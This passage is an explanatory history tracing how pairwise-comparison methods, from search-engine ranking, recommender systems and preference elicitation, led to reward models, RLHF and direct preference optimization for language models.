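All three differences were statistically significant. The win over the simple merger shows that the advantage did not come only from pooling five engines. But the result holds for one small group with similar interests. The learned weights favoured CiteSeer, an archive of scientific papers, which suited computer scientists but would not have suited most Google users. Joachims took this as an argument for tailoring search engines to small groups or individuals.

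### RankNet and the logistic loss

At Microsoft, Burges, Shaked and colleagues kept the pairs but replaced the weighted sum with a neural network called RankNet (*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, 2005). Instead of clicks, they used grades from 1 to 5 that people had given to some of the results for 17,004 search queries. They paired results for the same query that had different grades, and trained on about 3.5 million of these pairs.

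Let d be the network's score for result A minus its score for result B, and let p be the probability that A should rank above B. RankNet's loss is

loss = −p × d + log(1 + exp(d))

If A has the better grade, p is 1, and the loss becomes

−d + log(1 + exp(d)) = log(1 + exp(−d))

RankNet's loss is the logistic loss used to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Its training also closely resembles that of a reward model, with a query in place of the prompt and a web page in place of the chatbot's answer. Both train a network to give each item one score, and both compare only items that belong to the same query or prompt.

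Burges and colleagues took RankNet's logistic function from a 1988 paper on neural networks rather than from Bradley and Terry, and they took the idea of training on pairs from earlier machine learning research. They cited Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper only to say that its assumption was too restrictive, because no set of worths can make A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C. That is true, but RankNet has the same limitation, since a logistic function of finite scores never reaches 100%.

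RankNet scored 0.488 out of 1 for ranking quality on new queries, and the best older method scored 0.460. Both scores may be too low, because people had graded only about 1% of the test pages, and a good page without a grade counted against a system that ranked it highly.

### Purchases as comparisons

Joachims could use the links people skipped, but a shop's sales records show only what each customer bought. A customer who did not buy a kettle may dislike it, may never have seen it or may buy it next week. The usual approach was to mark purchases as 1 and everything else as 0, then train a model to predict those marks. A model that learned them perfectly would be useless for recommending, because it would give the same score of 0 to every item the customer had not bought.

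Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, a paper first presented in 2009, proposed Bayesian Personalised Ranking, which assumes only that a customer prefers each item they bought to each item they did not. It makes no assumption about the order of two items that the customer has not bought, and those are the ones the shop needs to rank. The probability that a user prefers item i to item j is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, so the method minimises

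Σ log(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) + λ‖Θ‖²

over all such pairs, where Θ stands for all the model's numbers and λ sets the size of the penalty on large values. In the main version, matrix factorisation supplies the scores, so r_i is the user's numbers times the item's. Apart from the penalty, this is the Bradley–Terry model with separate scores for each user. Rendle and colleagues cited RankNet among earlier work on ranking, but not Bradley and Terry.

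The three methods differ more in what they count as a preference than in how they penalise mistakes:

| Method | What counts as A beating B | Penalty when A leads by d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking support vector machine | The user clicked A and skipped B above it | max(0, 1 − d) |
| RankNet | A person gave A a higher grade for the same query | log(1 + exp(−d)) |
| Bayesian Personalised Ranking | The user bought or viewed A but not B | log(1 + exp(−d)) |

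Bayesian Personalised Ranking learns mostly from comparisons that customers never made. One of the test data sets contained 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers of an online shop with 4,000 items. The method assumes that the customer preferred each purchased item to nearly 4,000 others. This gives up to 1.7 billion pairs, so the program draws pairs at random instead of working through them all. The formula treats the pairs as independent, although thousands of them come from a single purchase. McFadden's logit model would treat that purchase as one choice from the items the customer had considered, but the analyst would need to know which items those were.

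The other test used Netflix ratings with the stars removed. Methods had to predict which films a person would rate, so a film someone hated counted the same as one they loved. The researchers hid one film that each person had rated and measured how often a method ranked it above films the person had not rated. Bayesian Personalised Ranking, using eight numbers to describe each person and each film, did about as well as an established matrix factorisation method using 128. The researchers also calculated that no single ranking for everyone could score above about 88%, and even simple personalised methods scored well above that. This is good evidence that people differ in what they choose to watch and rate, but it doesn't show that the method found films they would enjoy.

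### Duelling bandits

All of these methods learn from a fixed set of records. A search engine can also learn while it runs by trying new rankings on its users, but whenever it tries a poor one, somebody gets worse results. Computer scientists call this trade-off a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to divide their plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

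In the standard bandit problem, each play returns a sum of money. Clicks don't provide such a number, as the university search engine had shown, but clicks on a list that interleaves two rankings do show which ranking a user prefers. In 2009 Joachims and Yisong Yue, also at Cornell University, introduced the duelling bandits problem, in which an algorithm picks two options at each step and learns only which one won.

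Their algorithm for search starts with a set of weights like those in Striver. For each new query, it makes a second set by changing the weights slightly in a random direction, then interleaves the rankings that the two sets produce. If the user clicks more links from the new ranking, the algorithm moves its weights a small step in that direction. Otherwise it doesn't change them. Over many queries, the weights tend to shift towards values that produce rankings users prefer, even though no one scores the rankings.

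Yue and Joachims also needed to measure the loss to users from experimenting, without a score for each ranking. For each of the two rankings shown, they took the probability that a user would prefer the best available ranking to it, subtracted 50%, and added the two results. Suppose ranking A is the best, and users prefer it to B 60% of the time and to C 80% of the time. Showing B and C together then gives a loss of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, while showing A and B gives a loss of 0.1. Showing A against itself gives no loss, but the algorithm learns nothing from it. An adaptive conjoint survey doesn't face this trade-off, because respondents don't have to use the laptops it shows them.

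The measure requires a best option. In a related paper on choosing among a fixed set of options, Yue, Joachims and two colleagues assumed that the options have a consistent order. They also assumed that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Bradley–Terry scores always meet this condition. If users' preferences form a cycle, there may be no option that beats all the others, which leaves the algorithm without a clear target.

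## By what route did these methods reach agents trained on human comparisons?

A search engine collects comparisons from people who are searching anyway, but a robot learning to walk needs somebody to spend time watching it and saying which of two attempts was better. The researchers who first trained agents (robots or programs that act over many steps) on such judgements therefore needed methods that worked with few answers. They found some in preference elicitation, the branch of AI that chooses questions to learn a person's preferences quickly.

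### Which questions are worth asking

A manufacturer running a conjoint survey wants to know every part-worth because it might change any feature of its product, but a program that recommends a flat to one tenant needs only enough information to pick the right flat. In 2000 the computer scientists Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr designed a method around this narrower goal. Their program starts with probabilities for the preferences a person might have, revises them after each answer, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

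Suppose that, by the program's estimate, a tenant is equally likely to value flat A at 10 and flat B at 4, or A at 4 and B at 8. Recommending A has an expected value of 7, and recommending B has an expected value of 6. Asking the tenant which flat they prefer raises the expected value to 9, because the program can then recommend that flat. The question's expected value of information is the increase from 7 to 9, or 2 points. A question has no value in this sense if its answer could not change the recommendation, even if it reveals a lot about the tenant.

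Chajewska and colleagues chose each question by looking one question ahead. In 2002 Craig Boutilier of the University of Toronto treated the whole interview as a planning problem, because some questions are worth asking only for the follow-up they make possible. A year later, in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin used the value of information to choose which item a recommender system's user should rate next. The calculation was too slow to run while the user waited, so they did much of it in advance.

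### Searching for a favourite

In 2005 Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani combined Thurstone's model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes only that similar options have similar values. It estimates the value of every possible option and measures how uncertain each estimate is. Unlike simple conjoint analysis, it doesn't assume that an option's value is the sum of the values of its parts, so it can represent a buyer who gives a laptop extra points for being both cheap and long-lasting.

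Two years later, *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, used this model to help digital artists. To make a surface look like brushed metal, an artist has to adjust several sliders with names such as "Fresnel reflectance coefficient", and the sliders affect one another in confusing ways. The artist can recognise the right surface without knowing which settings produce it. So the program shows two images, the artist picks one, and the program uses the choice to decide what to show next.

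Brochu and colleagues pointed out that the program needs accurate values only for images the artist might want. It therefore looks for the image with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which an image might beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best image has a value of 5. A candidate with an estimated value of 5.1 and a typical error of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11. Another with an estimated value of 4 and a typical error of 2 has an expected improvement of 0.40, so the program shows the riskier one.

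The researchers tested this rule with five people, who had to find a given target among 38 materials by repeatedly clicking the image that looked more like it. They needed 8.6 clicks on average, against 17.9 when the program showed the image with the most uncertain estimate and 18.4 when it spread its choices roughly at random. Matching a target differs from expressing a taste, but it let the researchers check whether the search had succeeded. The method had more trouble with many sliders, and in simulations with six settings it did not find the best combination within 50 comparisons.

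Brochu and colleagues credited Thurstone and cited McFadden's Nobel lecture for the history of random utility models. They mentioned marketing only as a field where others might use their method and cited no conjoint studies.

### The best shortlist is also the best question

Many recommenders show several options at once, and the user's pick is evidence about their preferences. This seems to create the same dilemma as in duelling bandits. A list of the safest recommendations may reveal little about those preferences, while a more informative list may include options the user doesn't want.

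In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that this conflict disappears under fairly general conditions, because the same list is best both as a recommendation and as a question. They measured a list's value as a recommendation by the expected utility of whatever the user picks from it, and its value as a question by the expected utility of the best single option the program could recommend after learning the pick.

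The proof has two steps. First, asking the user to pick from a list is worth at least as much as recommending that list, because the program can always recommend whatever the user picked. Second, for any list used as a question, the recommendations the program would make after each possible answer form a new list. A user choosing freely from this new list does at least as well as one who has to accept the recommendation that follows from their answer, so no question can beat the best shortlist.

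Suppose exactly one of three flats, A, B and C, suits a tenant, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A shortlist of B and C has a two-thirds chance of containing the right flat. If the tenant is asked to choose from the shortlist and picks B, the program should recommend B, which then has a two-thirds chance of being right. The shortlist is therefore worth the same as a set of recommendations or as a question. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) notes that this is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant does better by switching doors after the host opens a losing one.

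The result applies only to choosing the next question, so in a longer interview it might still be better to ask about a list that is not the best shortlist. It also assumes that people answer accurately, or that their errors are equally likely whatever the options are worth. When errors follow the logistic formula, the best shortlist is still close to the best question, because people rarely choose a much worse option. With two options, the average loss from wrong choices is at most 0.28 points on the logit scale.

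The proof also suggested a fast algorithm, which keeps replacing a list with the recommendations that would follow from it until the list stops changing. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reported that finding the best question directly took two weeks for a database of 506 options. The new algorithm took 0.05 seconds, though it can find a list that is not quite the best. In the 2020 article's simulations with 187 student flats, other fast and exact methods based on the theorem found the tenant's favourite after roughly 10 to 15 comparisons. The simulated tenants never made mistakes, and the program started with the correct probabilities for their tastes.

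Viappiani and Boutilier shared a question format with conjoint analysis, but their rule for choosing questions came from decision theory. In the 2011 summary, they say that questions asking for a favourite from a set are common in conjoint analysis, and they cite a textbook co-written by Jordan Louviere, who had helped to create choice-based conjoint analysis. In the 2020 article, they also cite the polyhedral method of Toubia and colleagues as one of several that reduce uncertainty about preferences as fast as possible, whereas they themselves wanted to reduce only the uncertainty that affects the recommendation.

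### APRIL

Preference elicitation reached agents through swarm robotics, where many simple robots work together. An engineer may know what the swarm should do without being able to write a reward for each robot or demonstrate how one should move. But the engineer can watch the robots and say whether they are improving. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) introduced a learning method that needs only such judgements.

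First, the agent tries out a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it senses. The program groups similar sensor and motor readings and records the fraction of time the agent spent in each group. If a robot moved forward 60% of the time, turned for 30% and was stuck for 10%, the program represents its behavior as the list u = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

Second, an expert says whether this attempt was better than the best one so far.

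Third, the program looks for weights w that give better attempts higher scores, where an attempt's score is w · u. It fits them with the ranking support vector machine that Joachims had used on search results, with the robot's attempts in place of web pages and the expert's judgements in place of clicks. Akrour and colleagues cite Joachims's later papers for this method. The loss grows whenever the better attempt doesn't outscore the worse one by at least one point.

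Fourth, the program chooses the next policy to show, using a rule from a 2010 paper by Viappiani and Boutilier that Akrour and colleagues cite. It looks for the new attempt that would form the most valuable shortlist of two with the best attempt so far. Suppose three sets of weights fit the expert's answers equally well, and the best attempt so far is worth 5 under all of them. A new attempt worth 6 under all three would make the shortlist worth 6. An attempt worth 9 under one and 3 under the other two has a lower average, but the expert could keep the old attempt whenever the new one is worse. The shortlist is then worth (9 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 6.33, so the program shows the riskier attempt.

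Averaging over every set of weights that fits would take too long, so APRIL fits the weights only twice for each candidate. One fit assumes that the expert will prefer the new attempt and gives weights w⁺. The other assumes that the expert will prefer the old one and gives w⁻. The value of showing the new attempt is then approximately

(w⁺ · u_new) / F⁺ + (w⁻ · u_best) / F⁻

where F⁺ and F⁻ are the minimised losses of the two fits. An answer that fits badly with the earlier answers has a high loss and so counts for less. This shortcut gives up the theoretical guarantees of the original rule.

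Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems. In mountain car, the agent must drive a car to the top of a hill. In the cancer problem, it sets a drug dose each month for a year to shrink a simulated tumour without poisoning the patient. On both, after about 15 rankings, APRIL matched a rival method that had started from an expert's demonstration. The researchers concluded that a couple of dozen rankings could be enough to learn a competent policy.

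To make the results reproducible, the researchers used a formula instead of a human expert to do the ranking in these tests. In the cancer problem, a lower total of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year ranked higher. The tests therefore showed that the method needs few answers when those answers are consistent, but not that people could give consistent answers.

### Clips of one to two seconds

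Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback on a much larger scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. They write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as APRIL and a 2014 successor by the group that developed APRIL.

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns to collect as much of the reward predicted by a reward model as it can. The program picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses between them. The reward model learns from these choices. Because the agent keeps changing, people keep judging new kinds of behaviour.

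Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and the program ignores pairs that the person can't compare. APRIL's experts would have had to rank whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as APRIL, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

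The reward model scores each step of a clip, and the clip's total score is the sum of its step scores. The Bradley–Terry model then converts the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a person prefers clip 1. For example, if each clip has 25 steps, scored 0.10 each in clip 1 and 0.06 each in clip 2, the totals are 2.5 and 1.5, and the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour clip 1. People judge only whole clips, but steps that often appear in winning clips gradually get higher scores, so the agent receives a reward at every step.

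To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random, so a predicted chance of P becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05 and can't exceed 95%. This matters most when a person clicks the wrong button on an easy pair. If the better clip leads by 10 points, the ordinary logistic loss for the wrong answer is 10, but with the allowance it is 3, so a careless click can't distort the reward model as badly.

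To choose which pairs to show, the researchers usually trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. The program considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most. If the models give clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, a person's answer will correct at least one of them, but if all three give it 90%, the answer will probably change them little. Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ideally, they would have used the expected value of information, for which they cite APRIL, but they left that for later work.

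### What the contractors judged

Most of the judges were contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked. They typically spent three to five seconds on each pair. They followed the researchers' written instructions for each task rather than simply saying what they liked. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. For the Atari games, contractors first played the game for five minutes and then chose the clip in which "better things happen". These experiments tested whether people could pass on a goal that the researchers already had, not whether a program could discover what people value.

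The instructions also told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, not how the agent had got there. The method likewise adds up rewards within the clip and ignores what comes before and after. People may not naturally judge this way. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point for every step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards its destination, and another shows two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the method predicts an even split, although most people would prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) replaces the total with regret, which measures how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and agents trained with it behaved more as people wanted.

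### Backflips and long rallies

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. For comparison, other agents were trained on answers from simulated judges, which always preferred the clip with more true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones, depending on the task. Agents trained on 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

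People trained Ant, a four-legged robot, better than the simulated judges did, because the people had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The engineered reward already included a bonus for standing upright, but the robot learned this better from people's judgements.

Atari games were harder, and the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. Human answers usually did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer simulated answers. The best results with simulated answers varied by game. They came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. With human answers, the agent failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Human answers beat ordinary training in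 the racing game Enduro. An agent that drives at random rarely earns points there because it rarely passes another car, but the contractors gave it credit for getting closer.

Some of the tasks had no ready-made reward. Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, and a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results show what the method could do when the judges knew exactly what they wanted.

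When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on forever. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

The approach was also cheap. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, while the computing for one training run cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that collecting fewer comparisons would save little, since computing already cost almost as much. Preference elicitation had mainly aimed to save people's time, but for these tasks that was no longer as pressing.

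### Learning from behaviour and corrections

Economists and AI researchers also developed ways to infer rewards from what people do, without asking them to compare anything. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Stuart Russell set out the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000.

Economists had already studied a similar problem. McFadden's logit model explains a single choice, such as whether to take the bus. John Rust extended this kind of model to choices with later consequences, such as when a bus company should replace an engine. Replacing it now costs money, but waiting risks a breakdown. An analyst who sees when the company replaces its engines can estimate how it weighs these costs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) connects McFadden's and Rust's work to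 maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. In its simplest form, the chance that a person follows a path is proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. This is Luce's rule with whole paths as the options. The survey makes this connection in retrospect, so it is good evidence that the methods share mathematics but weaker evidence that the researchers learned from one another.

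Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome, for example, is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. It is also hard for people to demonstrate a task to a robot whose body is unlike a human's. Christiano and colleagues cite Ng and Russell's work as an option when someone can demonstrate the task, but they chose comparisons because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't produce.

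Another route ran directly from search engines to robots. In coactive learning, which Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2012, a system proposes a ranking and the user responds with a somewhat better one. The algorithm moves its weights towards the features of the improved ranking. In 2013 Ashesh Jain, Joachims and two colleagues used the same idea to teach robot arms how to move objects around people. A user who saw the arm carry a knife too close to someone could correct one point on its path without demonstrating the whole movement. The two papers share an author and an algorithm, but Christiano and colleagues cite neither.

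### Influence and convergence before 2018

The citations connect conjoint analysis to the 2017 experiments, but they don't show a single idea passing through every step, and little that was specific to conjoint analysis remained by 2017. Viappiani and Boutilier used a question format that was common in conjoint analysis. For their algorithm APRIL, Akrour and colleagues adopted Viappiani and Boutilier's rule for choosing questions, which had nothing to do with marketing. Christiano and colleagues kept APRIL's general approach of learning a score from comparisons and training an agent on it, but replaced its ranking loss and its rule for choosing questions.

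The logistic loss has a shorter and clearer history. Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper for it, along with Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, who used a similar rule in 1957 to study how people mistake one stimulus for another. They also compare their scores to Elo ratings in chess. They do not cite Thurstone, McFadden or any marketing study. Random utility models may still have had an indirect influence, since Akrour and colleagues drew on Brochu's work, which used Thurstone's model.

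Some of the closest resemblances to conjoint analysis are not supported by any citation. Choosing clips on which three reward models disagree is much like the polyhedral method, which picks questions that two imaginary buyers would answer differently, though both fit the answers so far. The allowance for random answers addresses the problem that led Abernethy and colleagues to replace the polyhedral method's cuts with penalties. Anyone learning from a limited number of fallible answers will run into these problems, so independent rediscovery is plausible. Influence through teachers or colleagues is also possible, but the citations give no evidence of it.

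Researchers at the time could see that several fields were working on the same problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* (2017) notes that marketers and psychologists called it customer choice, decision theorists called it preference elicitation, and AI researchers called it inverse reinforcement learning. The paper used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method from AI, to study consumers, so in this case marketing borrowed from AI.

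## How did the method move to language models, and how has its history been told?

The group that ran the 2017 experiments soon turned from robots to text. Other researchers had already tried to improve a translation program by learning from its users' reactions.

### Stars and clicks at eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues worked with eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish and let shoppers rate each translation from one to five stars. The researchers used about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles to train a translation model to favour the highly rated translations. The model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version on a scale from 0 to 100, was 28.38 before this training and 28.19 after it. The score was also 28.19 when the researchers assigned the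 ratings to titles at random, so the model had learned nothing useful from the ratings.

Imitating eBay's existing translations worked much better. A model trained on all of them, whatever their ratings, scored 34.47. Training on only the five-star translations gave 34.35, and training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.16. These differences were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on product titles, which the original training data had lacked.

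Kreutzer and colleagues also trained the model on shoppers' behavior. When someone searched eBay in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. A shopper who typed "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) might see a title that used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. The researchers took titles that shoppers had clicked and rewarded the model for translating them with words from the shopper's query. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46% to 68%, and the BLEU score reached 34.52.

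Most of this gain also came from seeing product titles. A model that imitated the clicked translations without the reward matched 63% of query words and scored 34.39. The reward therefore added about five percentage points to the measure it was designed to raise and very little to general translation quality.

The shoppers' star ratings did not correlate with those of bilingual experts, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that some shoppers were rating the product or the purchase instead of the translation. Having shoppers compare two translations of the same title would have removed that influence, because the product would be the same for both, but eBay showed each shopper only one translation.

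### The best of four

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it to continue stories in a happy or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Their work clearly descends from the 2017 paper, which they cite for their method and which shares three authors with theirs, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei.

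Annotators read a passage and picked the best of four possible continuations. The researchers offered four options to get more out of each reading, since the passage takes the same time to read however many continuations follow it. In early experiments they had asked for numerical scores, but people struggled to give them consistently, as food tasters had with their "rubber yardstick".

The Bradley–Terry formula covers only two options, so Ziegler and colleagues used the multinomial logit, which is Luce's rule in the form McFadden gave it. The chance that an annotator picks answer b is

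P(b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

and the loss is −log P(b). If the four answers score 2, 1, 0 and 0, their chances are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The loss is 0.49 if the annotator picks the first answer and 2.49 if they pick the last. A choice-based conjoint survey with four products per question uses the same calculation. Ziegler and colleagues presented the formula without tracing it to Luce or McFadden.

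After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for vividness. Training it to summarize took up to 60,000 choices and worked less well. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred the result to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

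### Pairs, rankings and strengths

In OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their annotators more closely. They wanted summaries that were good by their own standards, so they trained annotators to apply those standards and monitored how often the annotators agreed with them. They also showed annotators two summaries at a time instead of four, so the loss was logistic again.

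Annotators marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, but the loss used only which summary they preferred. The researchers tested whether to leave out the less confident answers and found that these were less useful than the confident ones but still worth including.

The data set contained almost 65,000 comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the original posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

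*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to a wide range of requests. It introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, trying to infer what the person who wrote each request had wanted. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs. This was a fast way to collect comparisons, since four answers give six pairs and nine give 36.

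But the pairs from one ranking are not independent. An annotator who wrongly puts an answer at the top of a list of nine creates up to eight wrong comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning quirks of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together and averaging their losses. Bayesian Personalised Ranking also treats related pairs as independent.

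Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected judgements during conversations for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each turn, the annotator saw two replies, chose one to continue with and indicated how strongly they preferred it. The researchers largely let annotators decide what counted as helpful or harmful. To collect data on harm, they asked annotators to provoke the model into behaving badly and to choose the more harmful reply.

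Richard Johnson's adaptive conjoint surveys had also asked which of two products people preferred and how strongly. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so a moderate preference counted as much as an overwhelming one. Developers can build strength into the loss, for example by requiring a larger gap between the scores when the preference is strong. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) mentions a 2023 model from Meta whose training took the margin between scores into account.

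Thurstone could infer the strength of a preference without asking about it, because he had many judgements of each pair. Most pairs of chatbot answers are judged only once, so a reward model has to infer the strength from judgements of similar pairs. This can work well. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated, meaning that if it gave a set of replies a 73% chance of being preferred, about 73% of them were.

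### Direct preference optimization

All these OpenAI and Anthropic projects relied on reinforcement learning, which is complicated and often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived a simpler method that needs neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model.

They started from the usual goal of the final stage of RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage. A number β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best possible model gives answer y the probability

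π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this solution to estimate how much reward their models were missing. The solution is hard to use for training because computing Z requires summing over every possible answer.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to express the reward in terms of the model:

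r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out. If s(y) stands for the first term, β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), the loss for one comparison is

loss = log(1 + exp(−(s_winner − s_loser)))

This is the logistic loss again, but an answer's score now depends on how much more likely the model has become to give it. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The scores then differ by log 4, so the predicted probability that annotators prefer A is 80%. With a smaller β, the same change in probabilities implies a weaker preference, so the model has to move further from the reference to fit the same choices.

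In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the new method did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. Its main attraction was simplicity, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training more stable and much easier to implement.

Direct preference optimization uses the same loss that Rendle and colleagues proposed for online shops in 2009, apart from their penalty on large parameter values. In both cases the developer directly trains the system that ranks the products or writes the answers. The comparisons differ in quality because annotators have read both answers, while a customer may never have seen the products they didn't buy. Rendle and colleagues also fitted separate scores for each customer, while direct preference optimization normally fits one model to everybody's judgements.

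The two methods also restrain the model differently. Rendle and colleagues derived their penalty by assuming, before seeing any data, that the model's parameters are probably close to zero. The reference model has a similar role in direct preference optimization, because the solution starts from the reference model's probabilities and adjusts them according to the reward. Rafailov and colleagues discuss duelling bandits among earlier work but not recommender systems, so the similarity looks like shared mathematics rather than borrowing.

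### What human comparisons are for in 2025 and 2026

People no longer make all the comparisons. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human comparisons to train for helpfulness, but a language model made the comparisons for harmlessness, guided by principles that people had written. An AI judge's choice can go into the same loss as a person's, so replacing annotators does not require a different model of choice.

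Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, describe the usual training data as pairs of answers judged by human annotators or AI judges. They add that in many academic studies, a reward model scores several answers to each prompt, and the researchers keep only the highest and the lowest as a pair. Nobody has to read either answer, and human judgement enters only through whatever data trained the reward model.

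In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a judge. A program checks the final answer against the correct one, or runs tests on the code, and the result serves as the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, a model it released in January 2025, largely this way, but still used reward models for general questions.

Human comparisons remain useful for qualities that no program can easily check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. In their 2026 introduction to RLHF, Liu and colleagues still present judgements by paid annotators as the usual way to train a reward model. The companies that make the leading chatbots do not publish what share of their training comparisons comes from people.

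### Competing accounts of the origins

Lambert and colleagues begin their history of RLHF with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to consider how likely an outcome is as well as how good or bad it would be. They then cover Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains, expected utility theory, research on how animals learn from rewards, and control theory, the mathematics of steering machines.

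Lambert and colleagues write partly as critics. Reinforcement learning developed around problems with a clear measure of success, such as minimizing energy use. They argue that developers kept its methods when they moved to human preferences, which vary with context and change over time. They also find it odd that writing on RLHF seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related problem, and attribute this to the path the engineering happened to take.

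Lambert and colleagues' history explains the final stage of RLHF better than it explains the reward model. It mentions Bradley and Terry only briefly, as the source of pairwise comparisons, and leaves out Thurstone and McFadden. Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* instead emphasizes psychological measurement and economists' models of discrete choice, so it better explains where the equations came from. But as a textbook, it groups ideas by their mathematics, which doesn't establish who learned from whom.

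The research papers themselves cite work on search engines, which Lambert and colleagues also leave out. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their approach to reward modelling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank". They cited a textbook on ranking search results and two of Joachims's papers on clicks, including the 2002 one. They also cited the eBay study as an earlier use of human feedback. Their 73 references include nothing by Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce or McFadden.

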